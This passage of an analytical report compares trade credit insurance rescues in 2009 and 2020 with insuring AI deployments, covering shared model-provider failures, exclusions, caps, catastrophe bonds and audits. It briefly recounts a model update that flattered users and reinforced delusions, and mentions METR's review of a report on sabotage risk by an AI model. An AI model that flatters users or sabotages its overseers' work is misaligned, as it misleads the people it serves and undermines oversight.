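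The British government responded in May 2009 with a scheme to sell suppliers up to £5 billion of extra cover. By the end of the year it had issued 109 policies worth £18.6 million, less than 0.4% of the maximum, and paid one claim of £81,000. These figures come from *Support to business during a recession* (2010), a report by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog.

Few suppliers used the scheme, largely because of its design. It topped up limits that insurers had reduced but not limits they had removed, and the top-up could not exceed what the insurer still covered. If an insurer cut a supplier's limit on a retailer from £500,000 to £200,000, the supplier could buy up to another £200,000 for six months. If the insurer cut the limit to zero, the supplier could buy nothing, even though it needed help more. Twenty of the scheme's 109 policies ended early because the insurer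 later withdrew the rest of its cover.

Ministers cut the premium from 2% to 1% in August and doubled the maximum top-up to £2 million, with little effect. According to Accountancy Age's *£5bn government trade credit scheme is branded a failure* (2009), the business department defended the scheme by saying that many companies had found other ways to adapt. Some probably had, but a company that had already lost the customer would also have had no use for the cover.

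### The pandemic

In March 2020 insurers started cutting cover again. Cover in Belgium fell from about €40 billion to €31 billion within weeks, according to the ESRB, and returned to roughly its earlier level after the state agreed in April to share the losses. Over the year, Atradius reduced its exposure by 8.6% and Coface by about 10%.

Only 13,000 suppliers in Britain had trade credit insurance in April 2020, but their policies provided £171 billion of cover across 650,000 buyers, according to ABI figures in Clifford Chance's *Trade credit insurance backstop for coronavirus-related risk* (2020). The government reinsured the insurers, an option it had considered and rejected in 2009. It took on 90% of claims up to £3 billion and all claims between £3 billion and £10 billion, in return for most of the premiums. Nine insurers with 85% of the market joined and kept their credit limits in place.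 Only 39% of the policyholders surveyed afterwards knew the scheme existed, which suggests it worked smoothly.

The government had expected to lose more than £1 billion. According to Meiske and colleagues, by March 2022 it had instead made a surplus:

£411.6m premiums − £44.0m claims − £149.7m insurers' expenses − £5.2m administration = about £213m

The surplus is consistent with a real danger, because the state was also paying furloughed workers, deferring taxes and guaranteeing loans, which kept many buyers from failing. One insurer told Meiske and colleagues that it would have withdrawn 20–25% of its cover without the scheme, but perhaps only 7–10% if it had known how much other support was coming. Uncertainty may therefore account for much of the cover that insurers withdraw in a crisis.

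Germany reinsured up to €30 billion of losses. Its insurers handed over 65% of their premiums, kept 10% of the risk and promised to maintain limits unless a buyer was in danger of insolvency or default. France authorised up to €8 billion through CCR, its state-owned reinsurer. CCR could top up a reduced limit or replace one that the insurer had withdrawn, which avoided the gap in Britain's 2009 scheme. The French scheme at first covered only domestic sales to small and medium-sized firms, but France extended it to exports and all buyers in December 2020.

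The ESRB lists the ceilings of these schemes but not their payouts. A ceiling is a poor guide to cost, since Britain's £10 billion scheme paid claims worth less than half a percent of its maximum. ICISA says the German scheme made a profit for taxpayers but does not say how large. Governments have been reluctant to publish such numbers. InsuranceERM's *Covid-19 trade credit reinsurance schemes remain a mystery* reports that the British Treasury refused the publication's freedom of information request, arguing that disclosure could weaken its position in future negotiations.

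### Do withdrawals deepen a recession?

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) thinks that when insurers expect claims to rise everywhere at once, they can no longer rely on premiums on sound buyers to cover losses on bad ones, so each has a reason to cut coverage limits early and sharply. The German government made a similar argument for its scheme in 2020, warning of a "domino effect" in which one insurer's cuts would push others to cut too. The ESRB judged trade credit insurance against five criteria for a critical function of the financial system and answered "mainly yes" to four of them.

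It also noted that regulators base insurers' capital requirements on past losses, which were lower because insurers cut limits in bad years. The capital is therefore enough only if insurers cut limits again in the next downturn. If a government simply ordered them to keep every limit in a recession, they might be unable to pay claims.

Two of the ESRB's member institutions, one of them without a vote, rejected the view that trade credit insurance is a critical function and could be a source of systemic risk. The note does not give their reasons, but it acknowledges the main arguments for their position, which are that trade credit insurance is uncommon in much of the world, that many companies prefer to carry the risk themselves, and that there is little direct evidence of harm to third parties.

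ICISA also disputes the label in its reply to the ESRB. It calls the right to cancel a limit "an important safety valve" that protects policyholders too, because they bear part of any loss. The ESRB suggests wider use of non-cancellable limits, but ICISA says this would price out some businesses and might make insurers leave the market. It thinks direct support for companies did more good in the pandemic than the reinsurance schemes, and it asks whether governments should support credit for businesses that would have failed anyway. ICISA represents the insurers, so it has an interest in keeping the right to cancel, but the ESRB concedes that non-cancellable cover would cost more and could make sellers careless.

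The Belgian figures are the best evidence for the ESRB's view. The average Belgian buyer can hardly have become a quarter riskier in March and recovered by May. The new support for companies may have helped a little, but the bigger change was in who would cover the losses. A limit evidently depends on how much risk the insurer can bear as well as on the buyer's condition.

Meiske and colleagues estimated that without the 2020 scheme, insurers in Britain would have withdrawn cover from £55.5 billion of sales. Suppliers would have given up only £6.1 billion of those sales, and competitors would have picked up more than half of that. The economy would have lost about £0.9 billion directly and £1.6 billion further up the supply chain. The model relies on what insurers and policyholders said they would have done, and it leaves out possible bankruptcies among buyers. The ABI, whose members wanted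 the scheme extended, predicted that about 10% of the buyers helped by the scheme would have failed without it. The ESRB cites an estimate that in the United States, which had no scheme, a 14% fall in cover reduced production by $46 billion.

Withdrawals of cover probably do make recessions somewhat worse, even though insurers are right that many of the buyers they drop are in trouble. An insurer that cuts its limit on a doomed retailer saves suppliers from delivering goods the retailer won't pay for. But if it cuts its limit on a healthy restaurant chain because restaurants in general are in trouble, it may help to bankrupt the chain.

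### One model behind many policies

AI insurers have not yet been through a crisis like 2008, but their policyholders depend on far fewer companies than trade credit policyholders do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues.

A change by one AI developer can reach every product built on its model. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable and reversed the change a week later, after users found that it flattered them and reinforced delusions. If a similar update made a model approve slightly too many requests, refund agents at hundreds of unrelated retailers might start overpaying at the same time.

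Some protection already exists because each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways, and because most developers, according to Trout and colleagues, keep a second provider as a backup. The backup helps if the first model stops answering, but much less if that model keeps giving plausible wrong answers, because nothing prompts the software to switch.

Trade credit offers two possible comparisons, a recession and the failure of one very large buyer. A recession raises the default rate across the whole portfolio over several months, but most buyers still pay. When a large buyer fails, its suppliers all claim at about the same time, but the rest of the portfolio may be unaffected. EU capital rules test insurers against each. One test assumes a downturn in which claims and costs use up the entire premium, and the other assumes that the insurer's two largest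 exposures default.

A defective model is more like the failed buyer. The problem starts at one identifiable company, can appear suddenly, and affects only the policyholders that use the model, so an insurer could in principle list those policyholders in advance. But a quarter of an insurer's policies might depend on a single AI provider, which is more exposure than any trade credit insurer would knowingly accept to one buyer. Atradius's buyer groups with limits of €1 billion or more together made up about 7% of its registered limits.

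The number of claims is also harder to predict than after a bankruptcy, because some deployers' own safeguards will catch the fault.

The comparison with a recession holds for causes that no single provider controls. If an appeal court widened the liability of companies that deploy AI, every policy would become riskier, whichever model the policyholder used. Trout and colleagues note that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring the American liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s. An attack that worked on every model would also make every policy riskier, and a new model could do the same if attackers used it. Anthropic's Mythos, unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser, so attackers with such a model could harm companies that have never used it.

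### A thousand policies

A simple example shows why a shared provider is so expensive to insure. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 AI policies with limits of $1 million, and each has a 1% chance a year of a loss that uses up the whole limit. If the losses are independent of each other, then

expected claims = 1,000 × 1% × $1 million = $10 million

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) × $1 million = about $3 million

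Now suppose that 300 of the policyholders use the same provider, and that there is also a 1% chance a year of a failure that costs each of them the full limit. This adds only 1% × $300 million, or $3 million, to the expected claims, but the insurer could now owe $300 million from a single failure.

| | Independent losses only | With the shared provider |
|---|---:|---:|
| Expected claims | $10m | $13m |
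| Standard deviation | $3m | $30m |
| Claims in a year when the provider fails | – | $307m |
| Money needed to pay all claims in 99.5% of years | $19m | $307m |

The $307 million consists of the 300 full limits and about seven ordinary claims from the other 700 policyholders.

Somebody has to provide that money in advance and will want a return on it. At the 7.25% cost of capital in Atradius's accounts, the insurer with independent risks needs about $9 million beyond its expected claims, which costs $0.7 million a year. The insurer with the shared provider needs $294 million, which costs $21 million a year. The possible failure therefore adds $3,000 to the price of each policy for expected claims and more than $20,000 for capital.

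Selling more policies does not solve the problem. With 10,000 policies, ordinary claims would become more predictable, because their standard deviation would fall from 31% to 10% of the expected amount. But if 30% of the policyholders still used the same provider, that provider's failure would cost $3 billion.

The result also depends on the chance of failure, which nobody knows. If the insurer estimated it at 0.4% instead of 1%, about $21 million would be enough to meet the same 99.5% standard, because that standard doesn't cover events rarer than one year in 200. The $300 million loss would still be possible. An insurer under pressure to cut prices would have a strong reason to prefer the lower estimate, and no existing record could prove it wrong.

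The example's share of policyholders on one provider, 300 out of 1,000, is close to average, but they are unlikely to all lose their full limits. If they lost 10% of their limits on average, the failure would cost $30 million. The insurer would have a very bad year but might survive it.

### Excluding the provider's failures

For now, insurers mostly deal with the problem by keeping limits in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding large outages at model providers. In the example, excluding upstream failures, as Trout and colleagues advise, would remove about two-thirds of the combined cost of claims and capital.

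How well the exclusion works depends on the evidence of what caused the loss, because the insurer normally has to prove that an exclusion applies. Suppose the provider updates its model on Monday, the developer rewrites the refund agent's instructions on Tuesday, and by Friday the agent has approved $200,000 in wrong refunds. The insurer blames the update, but the retailer wants to be paid and blames the new instructions.

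To settle this, an investigator would need a log showing which model version handled each request, what instructions it had and which tools it called. The investigator could then repeat the requests with one change at a time. If the new model works properly with the old instructions, and the old model works properly with the new ones, then only the combination failed. The policy would need a rule for that case. Nobody can run the test if the provider has already retired the old version. Trout and colleagues call such exclusions unenforceable without proper logs.

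Even if the exclusion works, it moves the loss to the retailer, the party least able to bear it. The retailer cannot inspect the model and may recover little from its supplier.

A narrower clause could exclude a provider's failure only when it affects more than, say, 100 companies. The policy would then still cover isolated faults. But a retailer's claim would depend on how many other companies had suffered the same fault, which the retailer could not know when it bought the policy and might struggle to find out afterwards.

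### A cap for each provider

Trade credit insurers cap their total exposure to each buyer, and an AI insurer could do the same for each model provider. If the insurer in the example risked no more than $100 million on any one provider, it could accept only 100 policyholders that use that provider's model, or accept all 300 and pay each at most $333,000 for losses the provider causes. With the second option, it would need about $110 million to pay its claims in 99.5% of years, and its capital would cost about $7 million a year instead of $21 million.

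This seems better than a complete exclusion, since the retailer keeps a third of its cover for the event it can least control. But the insurer would still have to prove the cause of each large loss, because the lower limit applies only to the provider's failures.

The insurer would also have to know which model every policyholder uses. According to Trout and colleagues, nobody tracks this systematically. In trade credit, an invoice names the buyer, but a retailer may not know whose model its refund agent uses, and the agent's developer can change the model overnight. If the developer keeps a second provider as a backup, the policy should probably count towards both providers' caps. A cap on model providers would also miss other shared dependencies. Three cloud companies supply about 60% of the computing that AI agents run on, and a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce product affected every agent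 built with it.

### Mutuals and catastrophe bonds

Caps and exclusions leave the largest losses with policyholders. To cover them, someone else has to put up the money.

One proposal is for the developers of the most advanced models to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. Trout and colleagues point to nuclear power, where insurers were estimating the likelihood of accidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very few accidents to learn from. They credit this partly to the engineers and on-site inspections of American Nuclear Insurers and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which is a mutual. Model developers would likewise understand each other's systems better than any outside insurer would, and sharing the cost of claims would give them a reason to inspect those systems.

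But they also compete fiercely, and all of them would be uncomfortable sharing the details of their safety failures. They are also too few to spread a loss very far. If three members shared a $9 billion loss equally, each would pay $3 billion. A mutual of deployers could have thousands of members, but most would depend on the same three providers and might all need to claim at the same time.

Catastrophe bonds bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors put their money in a trust account at the start and earn interest on it, plus a premium from the insurer. If a defined disaster happens, the insurer takes some or all of the money. Otherwise, the investors get it back.

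Suppose the insurer in the example sells $200 million of these bonds to cover the provider's failure, and investors want a premium of 5% a year (an invented figure) for taking a 1% risk. The bonds would cost the insurer $10 million a year. If it kept the $200 million of risk itself, it would pay $14.5 million a year for capital and expect to lose another $2 million a year. The bonds are therefore cheaper unless investors ask for more than about 8%. They might well ask for more, because investors in hurricane bonds can study decades of storms, while the firms that model such risks have barely started on AI.

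The bond also has to define which disasters trigger payment. If payment depends on the insurer's actual losses, the investors' money could stay locked up for years while courts decide the claims. A bond with a trigger that is easy to measure, such as a provider being offline for 12 hours, can pay within days, but it would pay nothing for a model that stayed online and gave harmful answers for a week.

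### Nuclear power and the role of the state

Trout and colleagues think that private insurers and investors could cope with disasters costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars. Beyond that, governments would have to provide most of the money. Trout and colleagues would combine these sources in layers, with private insurance at the bottom.

The Price-Anderson Act, which has governed liability for American nuclear accidents since 1957, is the best-known example. Its current layers, with rounded amounts, are as follows.

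| Damage from one accident | Who pays |
|---|---|
| The first $500 million | Private insurers, under a policy that the operator of a large power reactor must buy |
| The next $15 billion or so | All reactor operators, who each owe up to about $160 million per reactor after the accident |
| Anything above that | Nobody in advance; the operators' liability ends, and Congress decides what to do |

The middle layer costs very little until there is an accident, because the operators pay afterwards. It also gives each operator a reason to care about safety at the others' plants. In 1957 the government promised up to $500 million on top of the $60 million that private insurers could offer. Starting in 1975, Congress replaced that promise with the operators' payments. The private layer has been enough so far, even for the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the worst at an American power reactor,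 which led to payments of roughly $70 million.

Price-Anderson also avoids most disputes over cause. The operator's insurance covers anyone who may be liable for the accident, including the maker of a faulty valve, so victims can be paid before anyone works out who was at fault. An AI scheme could likewise have one fund pay for a provider's failure, whether the model, the developer's instructions or the retailer's settings caused it. The retailer and its insurer would then have no reason to argue over whether Monday's update or Tuesday's instructions caused the loss.

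The middle layer would be harder to copy. The United States has more than 90 power reactors, so an accident at one leaves plenty of others to pay. If three model providers had to raise $15 billion, each would owe $5 billion, including the one whose model had just failed. A levy on thousands of large deployers would spread the cost more widely, but deployers have far less control over how safe the models are. The legal cap also weakens a company's incentive to prevent damage it will never have to pay for, and victims of a very large accident would depend on whatever Congress chose to give them.

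Governments could also adapt what they did for trade credit in 2020. Under the Belgian scheme, the state paid 50% of insurers' losses up to a year's premiums, 80% of the part between one and three years' premiums, and 90% of the part between three and ten. Suppose the AI insurer in the example collects $40 million a year and the provider's failure costs it $307 million. On the Belgian terms,

state's share = 50% × $40m + 80% × $80m + 90% × $187m = about $252 million

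The insurer would pay the other $55 million, which is much easier to finance. The state would also pay half of the claims in ordinary years, so it would need a substantial share of the premiums to avoid a steady subsidy.

There is disagreement about whether to arrange such a scheme ahead of time. The ESRB warns that insurers and policyholders who expect a rescue will prepare less well for a crisis, but it considers improvised rescues worse, because governments design them in a hurry and nobody knows in advance what they will cover. British insurers kept their limits in place from May to September 2020 based on an announcement, before they had signed contracts. Trout and colleagues make a similar argument using the attacks of September 11, 2001. Insurers withdrew terrorism cover after the attacks, and building projects and airlines came to a halt until governments intervened.

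A scheme agreed in advance seems better for AI, provided that the state pays only above a high threshold and charges for the promise. Britain's 2020 scheme produced a surplus largely because of the government's far greater spending to keep the buyers in business, so the surplus does not show that such promises are cheap.

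## Do insurers' conditions reduce losses?

A government that promised to pay for AI disasters would owe less if private insurers prevented some of them. Supporters of AI insurance expect insurers to do so because they bear the losses, can see which precautions work, and can charge lower premiums to policyholders who take them, and because policyholders respond to lower premiums. The law professors Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in a Cato Institute article that insurers can even reduce losses better than the state, because regulators generally have no better information and are not paid according to results.

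However, insurance weakens a company's incentive to prevent losses, a problem known as moral hazard. Suppose the retailer could spend €20,000 a year on a part-time reviewer who would prevent €50,000 of wrong refunds. It would hire the reviewer if it were uninsured, but if an insurer paid 90% of the losses, the reviewer would save it only €5,000, so it would not. If the insurer then made a reviewer a condition of cover, losses would just return to what they would have been without insurance. Sceptics think most of what insurers call prevention only offsets moral hazard in this way. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout (2026) accepts this danger but argues that insurance can reduce harm where companies would have too little reason to be careful even without insurance.

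In the heater fire example, the retailer could pay only $1.5 million of the $5 million award. If passing all safety questions to staff cost $20,000 a year and reduced the annual chance of such a fire from 1% to 0.4%, it would prevent $30,000 of expected harm a year but save an uninsured retailer only $9,000, so the retailer would leave the agent unchanged. An insurer covering the full $5 million would save $30,000 a year in expected claims and could offer a premium discount larger than the $20,000 cost.

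With a $1 million policy limit, the insurer would save $6,000 and the retailer $9,000, which together are less than the $20,000 cost. The low limits on today's AI policies therefore protect insurers but also give them less reason to prevent the worst harms.

### How much of the loss the insurer bears

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for AI. According to Trout and colleagues, it covers only 28% of an insured company's losses in the average breach, and cyber insurers pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers. If reinsurers pay the same share of claims, the insurer that set the conditions bears about 14 cents of each dollar lost. The policyholder bears 72 cents, so it has good reason to be careful whatever its insurer does.

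A liability insurer can also cut its claims without preventing any harm. Trout describes cases in which lawyers provided by cyber insurers kept outside investigators' findings even from the policyholder. This may make a lawsuit over the breach cheaper, but the policyholder learns less about how to prevent another one. A trade credit insurer gains nothing by hiding why a buyer failed, because the unpaid invoice stays the same size.

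Trout proposes that the law require disclosure and assign liability more clearly. His example is American workers' compensation, which in the 1910s made employers liable for injuries at work. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, and Trout partly credits insurers' inspectors and safety engineers. Machinery also improved in those years, so it is uncertain how much insurers contributed.

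### A careful insurer and a careless seller

In trade credit, the insurer can reduce losses even if insurance makes the seller careless. Suppose the manufacturer loses €80,000 a year to bad debts before it buys a policy. The insurer then refuses any limit on its five weakest customers, which cause 40% of those losses, and the manufacturer stops supplying them on credit. Meanwhile it also stops checking its other customers so closely, and their defaults cost a quarter more:

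€80,000 × 60% × 1.25 = €60,000

Bad debts have fallen by a quarter, although the manufacturer is less careful than before. A study that compared only total bad debts would miss this decline in care. To measure it, researchers would need to compare how insured and uninsured sellers treat the same buyer, including how much credit they give it and how soon they chase a late payment.

Some of the €20,000 saving may also come from shifting losses to another supplier. If the five weak customers buy their parts from an uninsured competitor and then fail, the competitor goes unpaid instead of the policyholder, and the economy as a whole is no better off.

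### What cyber insurers learn from a questionnaire

In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. It hoped insurers would encourage good security, as fire insurers had encouraged sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to improve security.

One reason is that insurers rely heavily on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and still have old accounts without it. Checking properly takes expertise and money, and an insurer that spends on checks may lose business to one that doesn't. Schwarcz and Wolff say most insurers therefore set premiums by revenue and industry, which gives policyholders little financial reason to improve their security. They expect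 AI insurers to do the same, because AI systems are at least as hard to assess.

Some cyber insurers offer discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, but these may not change much either. On a $20,000 premium, the largest discount saves $5,000 a year, so a company considering a $50,000 security upgrade would need other reasons to buy it.

Requiring a safety measure can do more than offering a discount for it, because a company that refuses gets no cover. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, published by Tech Policy Press, links the spread of multi-factor authentication to insurers' worries about cyber risk. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, claims that cyber insurers' requirements improved protection for the whole industry, but it offers no data.

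Insurers agreed on minimum requirements only after ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a company's data and demand payment, had given companies a strong reason to adopt the same controls. This timing makes insurers' role look smaller. Trout and colleagues think that earlier agreement could have reduced the surge in ransomware that pushed up premiums in 2020 and 2021.

Trout replies to the sceptics that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan policyholders' systems continuously instead of relying on an annual form. He also argues that crude pricing has some value, because a premium that rises with the scale of AI use discourages excessive use. That is true, but such a premium would encourage the retailer to use its agent less, not to make it safer.

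### Why some cyber insurers have lower loss ratios

Trout and colleagues' main statistical evidence comes from the 20 largest cyber insurance groups in the United States. The quartile with the lowest loss ratios consistently did more than 20% better than the market. The gap between the best and worst quartiles was 53 percentage points in 2019 and 74 in 2020, during the ransomware surge. They infer that careful selection of customers and help with security led to fewer and smaller claims.

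A low loss ratio can have several causes, however. The table shows five invented insurers, each with 1,000 policyholders.

| What the insurer does | Premium per policy | Claims | Average payment | Loss ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing unusual | $10,000 | 50 | $100,000 | 50% |
| Charges more | $16,000 | 50 | $100,000 | 31% |
| Pays less of each loss | $10,000 | 50 | $60,000 | 30% |
| Accepts only companies that are already secure | $10,000 | 30 | $100,000 | 30% |
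| Helps ordinary companies improve their security | $10,000 | 30 | $100,000 | 30% |

Only the last insurer has prevented any attacks, but the insurer that turned away riskier companies has the same results. The companies it turned away still suffer attacks, either uninsured or at another insurer's expense.

The wider gap in 2020 is also weak evidence. A 40% rise in claims at every insurer, with premiums unchanged, would have widened a gap of 53 points to 74 without any insurer getting better at its job.

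Chance can explain part of the spread in loss ratios, since some insurers are bound to have a lucky year. It is a less convincing explanation for insurers such as Beazley, which Trout and colleagues say combine a low loss ratio with extensive security services. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone cannot explain such large differences. They may well be right, but security services probably also attract companies that already take security seriously, and this selection could explain much of the rest.

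An insurer could test a condition properly by choosing at random which policyholders must meet it first. Suppose that for a year it required 2,000 retailers to have an employee review large refunds, and did not require this of 2,000 similar retailers. If the first group made 70 claims and the second made 100, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about one time in 50. The insurer would then have good evidence that the reviews worked, and a rough estimate of the discount they justified.

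### Fewer losses for insured companies

Trout and colleagues also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. Their source is Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), which attributes the numbers to "insurance industry figures" and does not mention a survey. The report compares the "loss impact" on insured companies with the economic impact of cybercrime as a whole.

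These may be different measures. The economic impact could include costs that no cyber policy covers, for example, and those costs could have grown faster. The comparison also leaves out how many companies had insurance at the start and end of the period, and how good their security was before they bought it. Effective prevention could explain the result, but so could insurers accepting mainly well-protected companies.

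Allianz Commercial's own claims are more informative. It received around 300 in the first half of 2025, about the same as a year earlier, but their severity fell by more than half. Unlike a loss ratio, claim severity does not depend on the premium. Allianz Commercial mainly credits its policyholders' investments in security and early detection, and says that an attack that ends in data theft and encryption can cost 1,000 times as much as one stopped early. This explanation is plausible, but the figures cover only six months at one insurer, and police had also disrupted two large ransomware groups in 2024.

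Better security at insured companies may also send attackers elsewhere. Michael Daum, Allianz Commercial's head of cyber claims, says that criminals are "moving down the chain" to less protected companies, and that the firms that help victims now deal mostly with uninsured and smaller companies. If attacks on insured companies fell from 50 to 20 while attacks on uninsured companies rose from 50 to 80, insurers would report a 60% drop even though the total stayed at 100.

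This is less of a problem for ordinary AI mistakes. If the retailer's agent stops mistakenly approving refunds, other retailers' agents won't make more of these mistakes. But a fraudster who can no longer trick the agent may well try the retailer's competitors.

### Electrical fires and anaesthesia

Insurers' best-known success in prevention is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which property insurers helped found in 1894 to deal with the fire hazards of electrical equipment. UL wrote standards, tested products and certified those that passed. Retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect its mark, and electrical codes in the United States, Canada and Mexico now require independent certification for some products. This history is well documented, but it is harder to establish how many fires UL prevented.

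Trout and colleagues cite a circuit breaker that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking. UL issued a standard for the device in 1996, and the US electrical code began to require it in 1999. American home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019. Government engineers had estimated that the device could prevent at least half of electrical fires, so it probably contributed to the drop, but wiring and appliances also changed over that period. Insurers also no longer fund UL, so the example is stronger evidence for independent testing and building codes than for conditions in insurance policies.

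The anaesthesia closed claims project has a more direct link to insurance. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began collecting confidential files on settled claims. They studied what had gone wrong and recommended safer practices, and anaesthetists who adopted them had their premiums cut by 15–25%. This case includes all four steps of the argument for insurance: insurers bore the losses, learned from the claims which precautions mattered, and charged less to doctors who took them, and the doctors responded.

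Trout and colleagues report that deaths fell from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Death and permanent brain damage also fell from 56% of claims to 32%, but this is weaker evidence because the share would also shrink if patients made more minor claims. Premiums dropped even though the average payment per claim rose, which suggests claims became rarer. Supporters of the project widely regard it as a major cause of these improvements, but hospitals also gained better monitors, drugs and training in those decades.

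AI insurers could copy the method by pooling their claims files. Cyber insurers were slow to do this, and the largest formed a data-sharing company only in 2021. An AI claims project would also have to work much faster. A lesson from one anaesthesia claim could protect patients for decades, because the human body stays the same. Trout and colleagues note that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters, and by then the retailer's agent may be running on a different model.

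### What an auditor of AI can see

If claims arrive too late to show whether a policyholder's precautions work, the insurer has to rely on audits. An audit's findings depend on how much the policyholder lets the auditor see.

The most detailed public examples come from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy and later a revised version. METR published a review of each, with an appendix on its methods, so readers can see what changed between the versions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that the companies' redactions had hidden nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

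In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed part of another Anthropic risk report, on the danger of AI models automating research and development. METR updated this review too. It made both updates before Anthropic had revised the public report, and promised another if the revised version changed its opinion.

In March, the public report on sabotage was older than the version METR had, and Anthropic had redacted parts of it. The retailer's insurer could hardly expect to see more than the public report, because it has no contract with the model provider and its premium is too small to give it bargaining power. METR was also looking at very severe risks, so its reviews provide little evidence of how often a refund agent makes mistakes.

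The six companies that met the White House's AI task force were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). They are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, with control standards and board reviews due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors may therefore start work before there is an agreed standard to audit against. The accord behind these deadlines is nonbinding (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*), so a company that gave its auditor little access would not be breaking the law.

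Schwarcz and Wolff would prefer legal duties to report harms and carry out audits. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that a Californian law signed in September 2025 goes part of the way by requiring large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. Trout, who also supports that law, disagrees with Schwarcz and Wolff about how much insurers can achieve, but they all think that insurers need better information than companies will volunteer.

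### Who pays the auditor

An auditor hired by the company it examines has a reason to be lenient, because a company that fails the audit may hire a different auditor. UL has the same incentive, since manufacturers pay for its tests, but it has so many customers that losing one would do it little harm. An auditor of advanced AI developers might have six clients, and losing one could cost it a sixth of its income.

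Auditors of ordinary AI products have more potential clients, but the quality of these auditors is uncertain. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 500 firms sell AI assurance services in Britain, few if any of which are certified by the national accreditation service. They also point out that such firms stand to lose little money if a system they approved later causes harm.

An insurer has money at stake, so it would be a better choice than the retailer to appoint the auditor. The retailer could then no longer shop around for a lenient one. The insurer could pay the fee from the premium and occasionally send a second auditor to repeat the work. It might still want a quick and cheap audit when it is competing for new customers, which is when Schwarcz and Wolff expect standards to slip.

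AIUC has mixed incentives because it wrote AIUC-1 and earns money from the insurance tied to it. Strict requirements should reduce claims but also put off customers. Trout and colleagues, some of whom work for AIUC, compare AIUC-1 with three rival standards and find it the only one that requires systems to reach set scores in performance tests. They disclose the conflict of interest and list AIUC-1's drawbacks, including its cost to companies and its frequent changes. But their choice of what to compare favours a standard designed around performance tests.

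AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani sat on METR's board and had been its chief operating officer, according to the author notes to *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist). An insurer looking for an independent opinion on AIUC-1 should know about this connection, though it is not evidence that METR's reviews are biased.

Trade credit insurers also write the credit procedures that their policyholders must follow. This causes less trouble because the manufacturer does not show those procedures to its customers as proof that its parts are safe, and if the procedures are too lax, the insurer and the manufacturer share the loss. An AI developer shows its AIUC-1 certificate to customers, who may rely on it without insurance of their own. If AIUC-1 is too lax, some of the loss will fall on people who had no say in the standard and have no claim on the policy.

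AIUC could address much of this concern by publishing how often certified systems lead to claims and how many applicants fail the audit. A low claims rate would mean little if the audit turned away few applicants and the policy excluded the most common losses.
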